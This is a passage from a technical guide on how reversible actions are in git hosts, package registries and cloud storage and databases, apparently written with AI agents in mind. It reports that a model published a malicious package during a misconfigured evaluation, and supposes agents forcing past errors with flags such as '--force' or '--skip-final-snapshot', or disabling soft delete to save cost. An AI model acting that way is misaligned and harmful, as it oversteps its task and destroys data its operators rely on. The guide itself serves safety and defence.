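These methods are not equally dependable. Restoring a branch from a closed pull request is a documented feature, and the pull request's reference protects the commits. Deletions on the host don't affect a clone, but the clone may lack the most recent work. Fetching by hash works only if the host has not yet garbage-collected the commit, which it may do without warning. Leon found that some fetches failed because GitHub no longer had the commit, which he attributed to routine garbage collection or a deletion request handled by support staff.

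Bitbucket can remove commits particularly quickly. When someone resets commits in a repository that is over its size limit, Bitbucket automatically runs a full garbage collection, according to Atlassian's *Updated repository limits and automatic garbage collection*. This helps a user who has just pushed a huge file by mistake. But if an agent rewinds the branch too far while removing that file, Bitbucket may also delete good commits, which could then be recovered only from a clone.

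### Deleted commits that stay readable

The same leftover commits are a problem for an owner who wants them gone. Researchers at the security company Neodyme found that GitHub does not delete commits that a forced push removes from a branch. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (Leon, 2024) describes three ways fork networks expose data that people believe to be deleted or private.

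- **Deleted forks.** Someone forks a public repository, commits to the fork and then deletes it. Anyone with the hash can still read the commit through the original repository. Leon checked three often-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working API keys from deleted forks.
- **Deleted originals.** Someone deletes a public repository that has forks. GitHub makes one of the forks the new root of the network, and the original's commits stay readable through any fork, even one that never downloaded them. Leon told one company about an exposed key to an employee's GitHub account, which had wide access to the company's code. The company deleted the repository, but he could still read the key through a fork.
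- **Private forks.** A company makes a private fork of a private repository, adds features to the fork, then makes the original public. Anyone can read what it committed to the fork before that change. Later commits to the fork stay private, because GitHub then splits the network in two.

Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog and so has a commercial interest in such findings. But TechTarget's *Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed 'forever'* reports that GitHub confirmed the behaviour was normal for the platform. Leon's claim that the data stays available "forever" is too strong, since he later found commits that GitHub had removed.

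If one fork of a deleted public repository survives, the owner cannot restore the repository, but strangers can still read its commits through the fork.

Viewing a commit requires its hash, but GitHub accepts as few as the first four characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are only 65,536 four-character combinations. Large repositories need longer prefixes, because several objects can begin with the same four characters. A tool that Leon released in 2024 automates the guessing, which takes about 20 minutes for a small repository and possibly hours for a large one.

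Nobody has to guess the hashes of abandoned commits, because the saved event feed records them. Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, searched GH Archive for pushes since 2020 that contained no new commits. Such a push usually means that someone moved a branch back to an earlier commit, perhaps to hide a mistake. He took the "before" hash from each event, fetched the abandoned commits and scanned them with TruffleHog. He reports finding thousands of secrets that still worked, although Leon's account of the same research says hundreds. Brizinov earned about $25,000 in rewards for reporting them. One was a token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project. Anyone with the token could have changed the code or deleted the project. Istio's team revoked it soon after he reported it.

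Leon then estimated how many abandoned commits remain. His dataset held 15 million of these pushes, and in a sample of 1,500 repositories each push led to an average of 3.68 abandoned commits, which implies a total of about 55 million. The estimate is rough because Leon does not explain how he chose the sample. It also leaves out some common cases. For example, if a developer amends a commit to remove a password and then force-pushes the replacement, the search misses the push because it contains a new commit.

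GitLab and Bitbucket also keep abandoned commits readable by hash, according to Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*. The company found more than 22,000 working credentials on the two hosts in autumn 2025 and reported them to users and partners. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Developers had deleted the repository or made it private in 2.3% of cases and rewritten its history in 0.9%. None of these steps disables a credential, which has to be revoked.

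### GitHub's procedure for removing sensitive data

In its guide to removing sensitive data, GitHub also advises revoking a leaked credential first, which may make rewriting the history unnecessary. The owner has to remove data that can't be revoked, such as customers' phone numbers, from every commit that contains it.

To remove a file or piece of text from a repository's history, the owner makes a fresh clone and runs `git-filter-repo` on it. The owner then checks the result and counts how many pull requests the change will affect. Up to this point, the owner can discard the clone and leave the hosted repository untouched. The next command, `git push --force --mirror origin`, overwrites the branches and tags on GitHub and discards anything colleagues have pushed since the clone was made. GitHub describes the rewrite as irreversible after this push.

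Sensitive data may remain on GitHub even after a forced push removes it from a repository's history. The push cannot change pull requests' references, and the old commits may stay readable by hash through cached pages. To have the data removed, the owner has to send GitHub's support staff the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the first commits that the history rewrite changed. The staff then remove the pull requests' references or delete the pull requests, run garbage collection on the server and clear the cached pages. They do this only for sensitive data, and only if they judge that replacing credentials would not deal with the risk.

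The repository's owner must also deal with any forks that contain the data before GitHub's staff will finish removing it. GitHub will not provide contact details for the forks' owners, so the repository's owner may have no way to reach them.

Rewriting the history also changes commit hashes, which can break tools that rely on the old ones, and strips digital signatures from commits and tags. Closed pull requests may no longer show what they changed. Someone with an old clone can compare it with the new history and find what the owner tried to hide.

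The old commits, and the data in them, can also return to GitHub if a colleague or an agent runs `git pull` and then `git push` from a clone made before the rewrite. Anyone with such a clone, including an agent, has to make a fresh one or carefully clean the old one.

Bitbucket also preserves Git objects linked to pull requests. For companies that run Bitbucket Data Center on their own servers, Atlassian's *How do I remove sensitive/unwanted content that was pushed to my Bitbucket* warns that running `git gc` on the server's copy of a repository can seriously corrupt it. An administrator's agent that ran the command to finish the clean-up could damage the whole repository.

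## Package registries: publishing, unpublishing and yanking

A package registry stores finished pieces of code, called packages, each under a name and a version number. Unlike pushing code to a host, publishing a package makes it available beyond the people who work on it. Other people's software may download and run it before anyone has read it. The npm registry is for JavaScript, PyPI is for Python, crates.io is for Rust, RubyGems is for Ruby, and Maven Central is mostly for Java. Go programmers publish from their own repositories, and an official server keeps copies.

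An agent with a publishing token can release a new version with one command. It often can't remove that version afterwards, and no registry can delete copies that people have already installed.

### Why registries keep old versions

Most programs use packages written by other people, and those packages use others. If package A needs package B, B is a dependency of A, and A is a dependent of B. A project can specify an exact version of a dependency or a range. On npm, `^1.0.0` accepts 1.0.1 and 1.4.0 but not 2.0.0. Many tools write a lock file, which records the exact versions they selected so that the next installation uses the same ones.

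Relying on a specific version of a package only works if that version never changes. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, gives an example in *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* A team finds a bug in version 1.3 of a mathematics library and adds its own code to correct the results. If the library's author later fixed version 1.3 in place, the team's correction would make the results wrong. The author couldn't foresee this without knowing everyone who uses the library. Maven Central also requires a checksum (a hash of the file's content) and a digital signature for each file. According to Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components*, these let users prove that today's download matches yesterday's.

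Deleting a version does more obvious damage, because projects that require exactly that version can no longer install it. It also hinders investigations. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, points out that outsiders may be unable to tell a well-meaning maintainer from an attacker covering their tracks.

### The removal of left-pad

npm's present rules go back to a dispute over a name. In March 2016, npm decided that the package name `kik` should belong to the messaging company Kik and not to Azer Koçulu, the programmer who held it. Koçulu then unpublished `kik` and 272 other packages, which at the time he could do without restriction. One of them was `left-pad`, about a dozen lines of code that thousands of projects needed, often through several layers of other packages. Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time on 22 March, npm began to see hundreds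 of failed requests a minute.

Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a working replacement within ten minutes. npm let people take over an abandoned package name but not reuse its old version numbers, so he called his version 1.0.0. Many projects, including the widely used Babel and Atom, depended on `left-pad` through a package that required exactly version 0.0.3, so they kept failing. npm's staff restored 0.0.3 from a backup, which they had never done before, and finished at 4:55 pm, about two hours after Westland published his replacement.

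Soon afterwards, npm let publishers remove a version without staff approval only in the first 24 hours after publishing it. After that, they had to ask the support staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other installations. InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* noted that these rules would have stopped Koçulu from removing `left-pad`. npm later extended the period to 72 hours. Requests to remove older packages then became the most common kind its support staff received, so in January 2020 npm turned the staff's usual criteria into rules that the registry could apply automatically (npm, 2020).

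### npm's current rules

Under npm's current policy, a publisher can remove a package within 72 hours of publishing it, as long as no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have only one owner.

It is not entirely clear when the 72 hours start for a new version of an old package. The 2020 announcement applied the limit to individual versions as well as whole packages, but the current policy describes it as a rule for "newly created packages". An agent that has just released version 1.1.0 of an established package should not assume it has three days to withdraw it.

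npm counts only public packages as dependents, so it would let an owner remove a package that a company's private software relies on if no public package depends on it. A stranger can also block a package's removal by publishing another package that depends on it, much as a stranger's fork can prevent the restoration of a GitHub repository. Woodruff and Challande mention an npm package called `everything`, which at the end of 2023 depended on every public package in the registry and so prevented their owners from removing them.

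A publisher who unpublishes a package from npm can't restore it, and nobody can ever reuse the same name and version number, even to upload an identical file. If the publisher removes every version, even by mistake, npm also blocks new versions of the package for 24 hours. npm's staff did restore `left-pad` from a backup, but they did so to end a widespread failure, not because a publisher had changed their mind.

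`npm unpublish example@1.1.0` removes one version of a package, while `npm unpublish example --force` removes the whole package if npm's conditions allow it. An agent could easily leave out the version number and add `--force` to get past an error. According to npm's *Unpublishing packages from the registry*, the command also needs a one-time code on accounts that use two-factor authentication for changes. If only a person can supply that code, they have a chance to notice the mistake.

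npm recommends deprecation for packages that don't meet the conditions. The publisher writes a warning, which npm shows whenever someone installs the package, and the package stays available. Unlike unpublishing, deprecation is reversible.

### Yanking instead of deleting

Several registries let publishers yank a version, which means marking it so that new installations avoid it while its files stay available. According to *package deletion policies* (Denbraver, 2025), guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, installers usually skip a yanked version unless it is the only one that fits the request, so a project that asks for exactly that version still gets it.

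On crates.io, running `cargo yank --version 1.0.1` keeps new lock files from including that version, but projects whose lock files already list it can still build. Adding `--undo` reverses the yank, so an agent that yanks the wrong version can repair its mistake with one more command.

Go calls the same idea retraction, but the programmer has to publish a new version that lists the bad one in its `go.mod` file. From Go 1.16 onwards, Go's tools won't automatically upgrade to a retracted version. Jay Conrod, replying to Binet (2021) in *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?*, adds that the new version can also retract itself. If version 1.1.1 retracts both 1.1.0 and itself, 1.0.0 becomes the newest version that the tools will choose automatically. Publishing 1.1.1 is also permanent, so correcting a mistake in the list requires another version.

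According to RubyGems, `gem yank` has deleted the release file itself since April 2015. An agent that assumes "yank" means the same thing in every registry could delete a Ruby release when it only meant to hide it.

### What other registries allow

Woodruff and Challande compared 13 registries in 2024 and found that nine restricted deletion by users. The rules still differ a good deal among the largest registries.

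| Registry | Can the publisher remove a release? | Alternative to removal | Can anyone reuse the version number? | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours if it has no public dependents; later only with few downloads and one owner as well | Deprecate | No | Users' machines |
| PyPI | Yes, with no time limit | Yank | Not for a file with the same name | Mirrors and users' machines |
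| crates.io | Only by deleting the whole package, under conditions | Yank | No, while the package exists | Users' machines and direct downloads |
| RubyGems | Not normally after 30 days | Publish a fixed version | Plan on using a new number | Mirrors and services that follow new releases |
| Maven Central | No | Publish a fixed version | No | Build tools' local caches |
| Go module proxy | No | Retract | No | The official proxy and other proxies |

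PyPI has the most permissive deletion rules of the six registries. Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit but withdrew it in September 2025, after the discussion suggested that Python's process for technical standards was the wrong place to set PyPI's policies.

Several package deletions have broken other people's software. In July 2022, the maintainer of `atomicwrites` deleted the project from PyPI to remove its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete every earlier release. Software that depended on it, including the testing tool pytest, stopped installing until PyPI's administrators restored the files by hand. The following April, Codecov deleted its `codecov` package after a long deprecation period. Many customers ran the package in automated test systems and had never seen the warnings in the logs. Codecov put the package back with a single new release,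 but projects that required an older version remained broken.

PyPI's rules on uploading are stricter. Since January 2015, nobody has been able to upload a file under the name of a deleted one, according to a message that Cordasco (2015) answers in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*. A filename includes the project's name, version and file type. Deleting a whole project frees its name for other users, so a stranger could publish new releases under a name that people already trust, as long as the filenames are new.

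In July 2026, PyPI also began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that an attacker with a stolen publishing token could otherwise have added malware to an old release that people considered safe. PyPI knew of no such attack. Some projects had used late uploads to add support for new Python versions to existing releases, but PyPI found that only 56 of its 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

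Together, the two upload rules make it riskier to delete a file from an older release. The publisher can't re-upload the file, because PyPI doesn't allow filenames to be reused, and can't add a substitute, because the release is more than 14 days old. The publisher has to release a new version, and anyone who needs the deleted file depends on PyPI's administrators or a private copy.

Rust packages are called crates. Rust's *Publishing on crates.io* describes publishing as permanent and warns that nobody can delete the code. This is still true of a single version, but since early 2025 owners have been able to delete an entire crate. According to Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, they can do so within 72 hours of first publishing it, and releasing a new version doesn't restart that period. After that, the crate must have a single owner, no dependents on crates.io and fewer than 500 total downloads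 for each month since its publication, so a ten-month-old crate could have up to 4,999. Rust based these rules on npm's policy, and the proposal for them left open whether other people could reuse a deleted crate's name.

RubyGems' rules are less clear. In *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted* (rubyFeedback, 2024), a maintainer complains about getting that error message when he tried to remove an old version with bugs. RubyGems replied that it wanted to allow most removals but to discuss the ones likely to affect many people. The June 2025 version of RubyGems' *Acceptable Use Policy* is stricter and does not let owners delete their packages unilaterally. This seems to conflict with the `gem yank` command, which lets owners delete individual versions, unless the policy refers only to whole packages. Either way, an agent shouldn't rely on `gem yank` to withdraw a release.

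Publishers can't remove anything from Maven Central or Go's official proxy. Build tools that use Maven Central download each version once and then rely on their local copy, so many of them wouldn't detect a change to the file on the server. A Go programmer can delete the code's repository, but the official proxy keeps its copy so that other people's builds still work. Goproxy.cn, a separate proxy, is run for the same purpose, so a version can survive in more than one place.

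Go's tools also check each download against a public database of checksums, so not even the author can change a published version without detection (The Go Blog). In a reply to Carr's *"go-import" is great, we need "go-delete"* (2024), Sean Liao states that code can be removed from the proxy, but its checksum can't be removed from the database. The checksum doesn't reveal the code, but it prevents anyone from quietly reusing the version number for different code.

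### An agent publishes a bug

Suppose an agent maintains a package at version 1.0.0 and publishes 1.1.0 with a bug that rounds prices incorrectly. It can compensate by publishing a corrected version, 1.1.1. If the fix will take a while, the agent can first republish the 1.0.0 code as 1.1.1, provided nobody has started to rely on the new features in 1.1.0. Projects that accept any version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 will then get 1.1.1 the next time they install without a lock file.

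The agent should also deprecate, yank or retract 1.1.0 where the registry allows it. Rust's *cargo yank* documentation describes the usual order as publishing the replacement before yanking the bad version. If the agent yanked 1.1.0 first, a new project that needed at least that version would have nothing to install until the replacement was published.

Trying to replace 1.1.0 would make matters worse. If the agent unpublishes it from npm and uploads the corrected code under the same number, npm rejects the upload, and the agent has to call it 1.1.1 after all. Private projects with 1.1.0 in their lock files can no longer install it. If the agent had left it in place with a warning, those projects would still have had the bug, but their owners could have chosen when to upgrade.

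Some people will keep using 1.1.0 for months, because a lock file selects it until somebody updates the file. A new version also can't correct prices that a shop has already charged. The shop has to find those orders and refund the customers.

### An agent publishes a password

Now suppose that version 1.1.0 works but contains a settings file with the password to a company database. Publishing 1.1.1 without the file does not compensate for this, because version 1.1.0 is still available and anyone who compares the two can see what the agent took out.

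Yanking doesn't do much to protect a leaked credential either. Rust's manual warns that nobody can tell whether someone has copied the credential from a published crate, and that people can still download a yanked version directly. Removing the files, where the registry permits it, reduces the number of people who might find the credential later. But RubyGems notifies several hundred other services when a publisher uploads a new package, and any of them may fetch it before the publisher notices the mistake.

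npm used a similar example when it announced its 2016 policy. An employee working late publishes a private package called `secrets` by accident and removes it within minutes. He still treats the contents as disclosed and spends the rest of the evening resetting passwords and apologising to his colleagues. The agent's owner should do the same before spending time on removing the package.

If the file contains customers' personal data, the publisher can't fix the leak by replacing a password, but can ask the registry's staff to remove the package. Many registries will do this for legal or privacy reasons even when their rules prevent the publisher from deleting it. The staff can remove only the copies they control. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package during a misconfigured evaluation, and that the package had run on 15 systems.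 Removing a package from a registry does not delete installed copies like these.

### Checks before publishing

The best time to catch either mistake is before the upload. `cargo package --list` prints the files a Rust package will contain, so an agent could spot a settings file that shouldn't be there. `cargo publish --dry-run` prepares the package and checks that it compiles, but doesn't upload it. These checks would probably catch the password file but not the rounding bug, since code that calculates the wrong price can still compile.

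On Maven Central, an upload that passes the registry's checks waits until the publisher either drops it or presses "Publish". Sonatype warns that nobody can remove or change it once it is published. This resembles Gray's advice to delay a real action until everything else has succeeded. An agent could prepare and upload the release, then leave a person to press "Publish".

PyPI doesn't yet have a standard equivalent, although a proposal for "staged previews" is under discussion. It runs a separate site, TestPyPI, where publishers can check that a package uploads and installs correctly without adding it to the main registry. TestPyPI is also public, so a password uploaded there is just as exposed.

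## Cloud storage and databases: soft deletion, versions and backups

Cloud providers usually carry out a customer's deletion because the data belongs to the customer, while package registries often refuse deletions because other people's software depends on the files. Whether the customer can recover the data depends largely on settings that someone chose or left at their defaults before the mistake.

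The largest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many companies also keep data with Snowflake, which runs databases for analysis. All four can keep earlier states of a customer's data, but they differ in what they keep, for how long, and who can restore it.

### Versions and delete markers

Amazon S3, AWS's file-storage service, keeps files in buckets. New buckets have versioning turned off, so deleting a file or uploading another with the same name permanently removes the original.

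With versioning on, S3 gives every upload its own version ID and keeps the earlier versions. A delete request that names a file without a version ID removes no data. S3 adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the file's current version. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, S3 then behaves as if the file were gone, leaving it out of ordinary listings and answering requests for it with a "404 Not Found" error. The error includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true`, which an agent can check for before reporting the file as lost.

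Deleting the marker brings the file back by making the version beneath it current again. Running `aws s3api delete-object` with the marker's version ID does this, but running it with the ID of the version beneath permanently deletes that version. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, only the bucket's owner can remove a specific version. The owner can delegate this permission, but an agent doesn't need it to undo an ordinary deletion. If the agent can read old versions and upload files, it can copy the old version back under the same name without deleting anything.

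S3 has no fixed retention window. Old versions stay until somebody deletes them or a lifecycle rule (a standing instruction to delete or move files of a certain age) removes them. An application that overwrites one file every minute creates more than ten thousand versions in a week. AWS suggests deleting old versions automatically, for example 30 days after a newer one replaces them, which would give customers 30 days from the replacement to recover a version.

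When versioning is suspended, S3 keeps existing versions but gives each new upload the version ID "null". A file can have only one null version, so a second upload overwrites the first. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a simple delete request permanently removes the null version and still adds a delete marker. An agent that sees the marker might promise that the data is recoverable when no version remains.

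### Soft delete

Google's Cloud Storage normally keeps deleted and overwritten files hidden for seven days, during which customers can only list or restore them. Nobody can purge a file early, so an agent can't make a mistaken deletion permanent by repeating it, as it could on S3 by deleting each version.

Restoring a soft-deleted file creates a new copy and leaves the soft-deleted original in place until its retention period ends. If another file now has the same name, the restored copy may replace that file, which then becomes recoverable.

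Restoring a whole bucket through the command line or the API brings it back empty, and the user then has to restore its files separately. Google's web console can do both at once. An agent that restores a bucket from the command line and finds it empty might wrongly conclude that the files are gone. It may also lack permission to restore them, because soft delete does not bring back the access rules on some folders.

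Google fixes each file's retention window when the file is deleted, so the order of events matters if someone changes the soft delete setting. If an agent deletes a folder of photographs and then turns soft delete off, the photographs stay recoverable for the full seven days. If the agent turns soft delete off first, the change takes effect within about 30 seconds, and any photographs it deletes after that are gone at once. Google charges for soft-deleted data, so an agent instructed to cut costs has a reason to turn soft delete off. Google Cloud recommends keeping temporary files in a separate bucket without soft delete, which avoids the charge for those files and leaves other files protected.

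Azure stores files, which it calls "blobs", in containers, and blobs and containers have separate soft-delete settings. Soft delete for blobs does not protect against the deletion of their container. Microsoft (2021) introduced soft delete for containers so that customers could recover deleted containers without contacting its staff.

Azure turns on soft delete for blobs by default in storage accounts created through its web portal, but not in accounts created with its command-line tools, according to Cloudaware, a company that sells cloud-management software. Agents mostly work through such tools, so an account that an agent sets up may lack this protection.

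### Why ROLLBACK stops working after a commit

A database's built-in undo works only on unfinished transactions. A programmer opens a transaction with `BEGIN`, makes changes, and ends it with either `COMMIT`, which saves them, or `ROLLBACK`, which undoes them.

Suppose an agent means to delete 12 test orders, and the database reports that it has deleted 48,000 rows. If the agent has not committed the transaction, other users normally still see all 48,000 orders, and `ROLLBACK` cancels the deletion. PostgreSQL can undo the deletion because it leaves the old rows on disk and records which transaction deleted them. MySQL can because it keeps the old values in a separate undo log.

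`ROLLBACK` has no effect after `COMMIT`, because other users can make changes based on the new data and the database may discard the old rows whenever it needs the space. PostgreSQL may leave deleted rows on disk for some time, but it has no ordinary command for reading them.

Many database tools, like the SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested, commit each statement at once unless the user has opened a transaction, so an agent may commit without realising it. The risk of dropping a table also depends on the database. PostgreSQL lets a user roll back `DROP TABLE` before committing, but MySQL commits it immediately, even in the middle of a transaction, along with the transaction's earlier changes.

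After a commit, anyone who has not saved the old values needs an earlier copy of the database.

### Snapshots and point-in-time restore

A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Many systems save space by storing only the data that has changed since the previous snapshot. A snapshot taken just before a risky change captures the state to restore if the change goes wrong. A nightly snapshot is less useful for a mistake made in the afternoon, because it contains none of that day's work.

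Point-in-time restore can return a database to almost any moment, including those between snapshots. A database logs each change so that it can recover committed work after a crash. If the provider keeps a base copy and all the log since then, it can restore the copy and repeat the logged changes in order up to the chosen time. With a base copy from 02:00, a restore to 14:02 repeats just over twelve hours of changes.

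RDS, AWS's service for running ordinary databases, starts a point-in-time restore from the snapshot closest to the chosen time, then reapplies the changes made after it. The restore can be slow if there are many changes, according to AWS's *Why does the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance take*.

RDS saves the log every five minutes, so the latest moment available for a restore is usually a few minutes ago. An agent that notices a mistake immediately may have to wait before it can restore the database to the second before the mistake. More seriously, AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS* warns that certain settings in Microsoft's SQL Server database can create a gap in the log that RDS doesn't detect, and the restore may then fail.

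RDS always restores into a new instance (a separate running copy of the database) and leaves the original unchanged. DynamoDB, AWS's database for simple records that programs look up by key, also restores into a new table.

### A table dropped at 14:03

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders and product reviews in one database, with point-in-time restore enabled. An agent drops the `reviews` table at 14:03 and commits. Orders keep coming in, and nobody notices that the reviews are missing from the website until 16:30.

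A restore to 14:02 rebuilds the whole database, including the reviews. If the shop switches to the rebuilt database, it gets the reviews back but loses the orders placed in the two hours and 28 minutes since then, so it no longer knows what to send to customers who have already paid.

*Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the application hosting company Railway, describes a safer way to restore data. Railway rebuilds the database next to the original, which keeps running. Someone then checks the rebuilt table and copies it into the original database.

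| Data | Switching to the restored database | Copying only the reviews back |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews written before 14:02 | Recovered | Recovered |
| Reviews written between 14:02 and 14:03 | Lost | Lost |
| Orders placed after 14:02 | Lost | Kept |
| Reviews submitted from 14:03 to 16:30 | Never saved | Never saved |

The shop could shrink the gap before 14:03 by finding the exact second of the drop in its logs and restoring to just before it. Neither method can recover reviews that customers submitted while the table was missing, because they were never stored in the database.

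Copying the table back takes some care. If a customer closed their account at 15:00, their old reviews would now reappear. The drop may also have removed access permissions and links to other tables, which someone has to recreate. On RDS, the new instance starts with default settings unless the user specifies others, so a program that connects to it may behave slightly differently.

If the agent had instead changed every price in a `products` table at 14:03, copying the whole table back would overwrite any prices staff had corrected since. The shop would have to compare the two tables row by row and restore only the prices that still had the agent's values.

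### Time travel and fail-safe

Snowflake and BigQuery, Google's database for analysis, both have a feature called "time travel" that lets customers read old data without rebuilding anything. In Snowflake, the shop could run `UNDROP TABLE reviews` and have the table back at once. If somebody had already created another `reviews` table, the command would fail until they renamed the new one. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* also describes how to clone a table as it stood at a chosen time, or just before a particular command ran. The second option is handy for an agent, which can record the ID of each command it runs.

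BigQuery's time travel feature lets users copy a deleted table to a new name by giving a time at which it still existed. The copy may lack metadata, such as descriptions, because time travel doesn't restore it. If a table has, or once had, rules on who can read which rows, only users with a special permission can view its past data. An agent without that permission might be able to delete a table that it can't recover.

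After time travel ends, both services keep the data for another seven days, a period they call "fail-safe". Snowflake's version is for its own staff to use after serious failures. A customer has to open a support case, and recovery takes several hours to several days. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* describes recovery as best effort only. Transient tables, a cheaper kind, have no fail-safe.

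According to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*, BigQuery's support staff now grant the customer temporary access to copy the table out. Large tables can need several attempts, and the copy has to finish before the seven-day fail-safe period ends, so a customer who asks for help on the last day may still lose the data.

### Recovery windows by service

These limits come from the providers' documentation as of October 2026, though Microsoft's statement about containers dates from 2021. The recovery windows apply only if nobody has changed the settings.

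| Service and protection | On by default? | Default window | Longest window | Who can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, versioning | No | No time limit once on | No time limit | Customer |
| Amazon RDS, automated backups | Yes | 7 days if created in the web console, 1 day through the API or command line | 35 days | Customer |
| Amazon DynamoDB, point-in-time restore | No | 35 days once on | 35 days | Customer |
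| Google Cloud Storage, soft delete | Yes | 7 days | 90 days | Customer |
| BigQuery, time travel | Yes | 7 days | 7 days | Customer |
| BigQuery, fail-safe | Yes | 7 further days | Fixed | Customer, after Google's staff grant access |
| Google Cloud, deleted project | Yes | 30 days | Fixed | Project owner, but perhaps not all data |
| Azure Blob Storage, soft delete for blobs | In the web portal | 7 days | 365 days | Customer |
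| Azure Blob Storage, soft delete for containers | In the web portal | 7 days | 365 days | Customer |
| Snowflake, Time Travel | Yes | 1 day | 1 day on Standard, 90 days on Enterprise | Customer |
| Snowflake, Fail-safe | Yes, for permanent tables | 7 further days | Fixed | Snowflake's staff |

The RDS row shows the same pattern as Azure's defaults. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, a database created in the console keeps seven days of backups by default, but one created through the API without specifying a retention period keeps only one. If an agent creates a database this second way on Friday and damages it that evening, the backups from before the damage may be gone by Monday.

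RDS can also keep backups for longer than the stated number of days, because it doesn't count time when the database is stopped. Stopping a damaged database therefore keeps its existing backups from expiring while people work out what happened, but it also takes the service offline.

### How a window fails before it ends

Some recovery features work only if they were turned on before the mistake. According to AWS's *Enable point-in-time recovery in DynamoDB*, the restore window begins only after somebody turns the feature on. Railway's window begins with the first base copy made after the feature is turned on. An agent that turns on either feature after deleting the wrong records protects only the remaining data.

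**Deleting an RDS database through the API also deletes its automated backups unless the request is set to keep them.** This is the most dangerous default among these services. A customer may lose 35 days of backups, which AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* describes as unrecoverable. Manual snapshots survive, as do backups the customer has copied to another region.

A request to delete an RDS database must either name a final snapshot, which RDS takes before deleting anything, or explicitly skip it. An agent that gets an error about the missing name could add `--skip-final-snapshot` to clear the error, and lose its best chance of recovery. In the web console, a user has to type "delete me". Databases created there also have deletion protection, which blocks the request until someone turns the protection off. An agent with permission to change the database's settings can do that with one more command.

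A customer who has deleted everything should contact support at once. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the backups as unrecoverable, and nobody should count on recovery.

In Snowflake, dropping a database can shorten the time you have to recover its tables, because Snowflake then applies the database's recovery window to everything inside. If a table has a 90-day window and its database has a one-day window, you have 90 days to recover the table after dropping it alone, but only one day after dropping the whole database.

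**Shortening the window.** An agent can also lose old copies by shortening the recovery window. If it cuts DynamoDB's window from 35 days to one, the customer immediately can no longer restore to any earlier day. This saves no money, because AWS charges the same for any length. If a Snowflake user cuts a live table's window from ten days to one, the older history moves to fail-safe, where only Snowflake's staff can reach it. Changing the window on a Snowflake schema (a group of tables) does not affect tables already dropped, and BigQuery also keeps deleted tables for the window that applied when they were deleted.

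A mistaken lifecycle rule may do nothing visible for weeks and then delete thousands of files at once. In an S3 bucket with versioning, a rule that expires current versions just adds delete markers, but a rule that expires old versions removes data permanently. If both are set to 30 days, they destroy a file about 60 days after upload, without any person or agent sending a delete request. On Google Cloud Storage, files deleted by a rule still go through soft delete, and no rule can purge them early.

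If a program overwrites a good file with an empty one, the file name remains, so a check for missing files won't detect the loss. People may take longer to notice than they would with a deletion, and the recovery window may have closed by then. Versioning on S3 and soft delete on Google's Cloud Storage protect against overwriting as well as deletion.

When someone deletes a DynamoDB table that has point-in-time restore on, AWS automatically keeps a backup of it for 35 days. The backup holds only the table's state just before the deletion, so if an agent fills a table with wrong values and then deletes it to start again, the backup contains the wrong values.

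### When the whole account goes

A recovery window within an account is of no use if the account itself is deleted. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects, and a project's owner can restore one within 30 days of shutting it down. But Google warns that some of the project's contents, including files in Cloud Storage, are deleted much sooner and may not be restored with it. Customers can't use soft delete to recover files from a deleted project, even if they had set its retention period to 90 days.

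Google Cloud advises customers to place a lien on important projects, which blocks deletion until someone removes the lien, or to keep backups in a different project. Azure's soft delete for blobs doesn't protect against the deletion of a storage account. An unpaid bill can also lead to data loss, since closing a Google billing account shuts down the services that depend on it and may cause their data to be deleted.

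In 2024, a provider's own mistake caused such a loss. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members, kept copies of its systems in two Google Cloud regions. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that Google accidentally deleted UniSuper's subscription and both copies with it. The outage began on 29 April, and members couldn't use their online accounts again until 15 May. According to the newsletter, a backup that UniSuper kept with another provider saved the fund's data.

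Google's own review, published later that month, described a narrower failure. It traced the deletion to a setting that Google's staff had left blank when creating the system, and reported that backups in Google's storage service survived and helped with the recovery. The newsletter's claim that UniSuper would otherwise have lost everything may therefore be too strong.

On either account, the two-region copy did not help. Copies in two regions protect against a fire or power failure in one region, but a single administrative action can delete both. That action can't delete a backup held with another provider under a separate login. The agent must also be unable to reach that backup. A second provider offers much less protection if the agent's machine holds passwords for both.

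An outside copy also helps when a provider blocks an account without deleting anything. Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the company's service offline, and The Pragmatic Engineer republished its article afterward, in May 2026.

A backup stored elsewhere can still be incomplete or unreadable. Railway advises customers to practise restoring a backup into an empty database, compare the number of rows in each table, and record how long the restore took and how old the data was. With nightly backups, a customer could lose up to a day's work even if the restore succeeds.

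### Retention locks

A retention lock makes the storage service refuse to delete a copy before a set date. Unlike a warning or a confirmation box, it works even if an agent has completely misunderstood its task.

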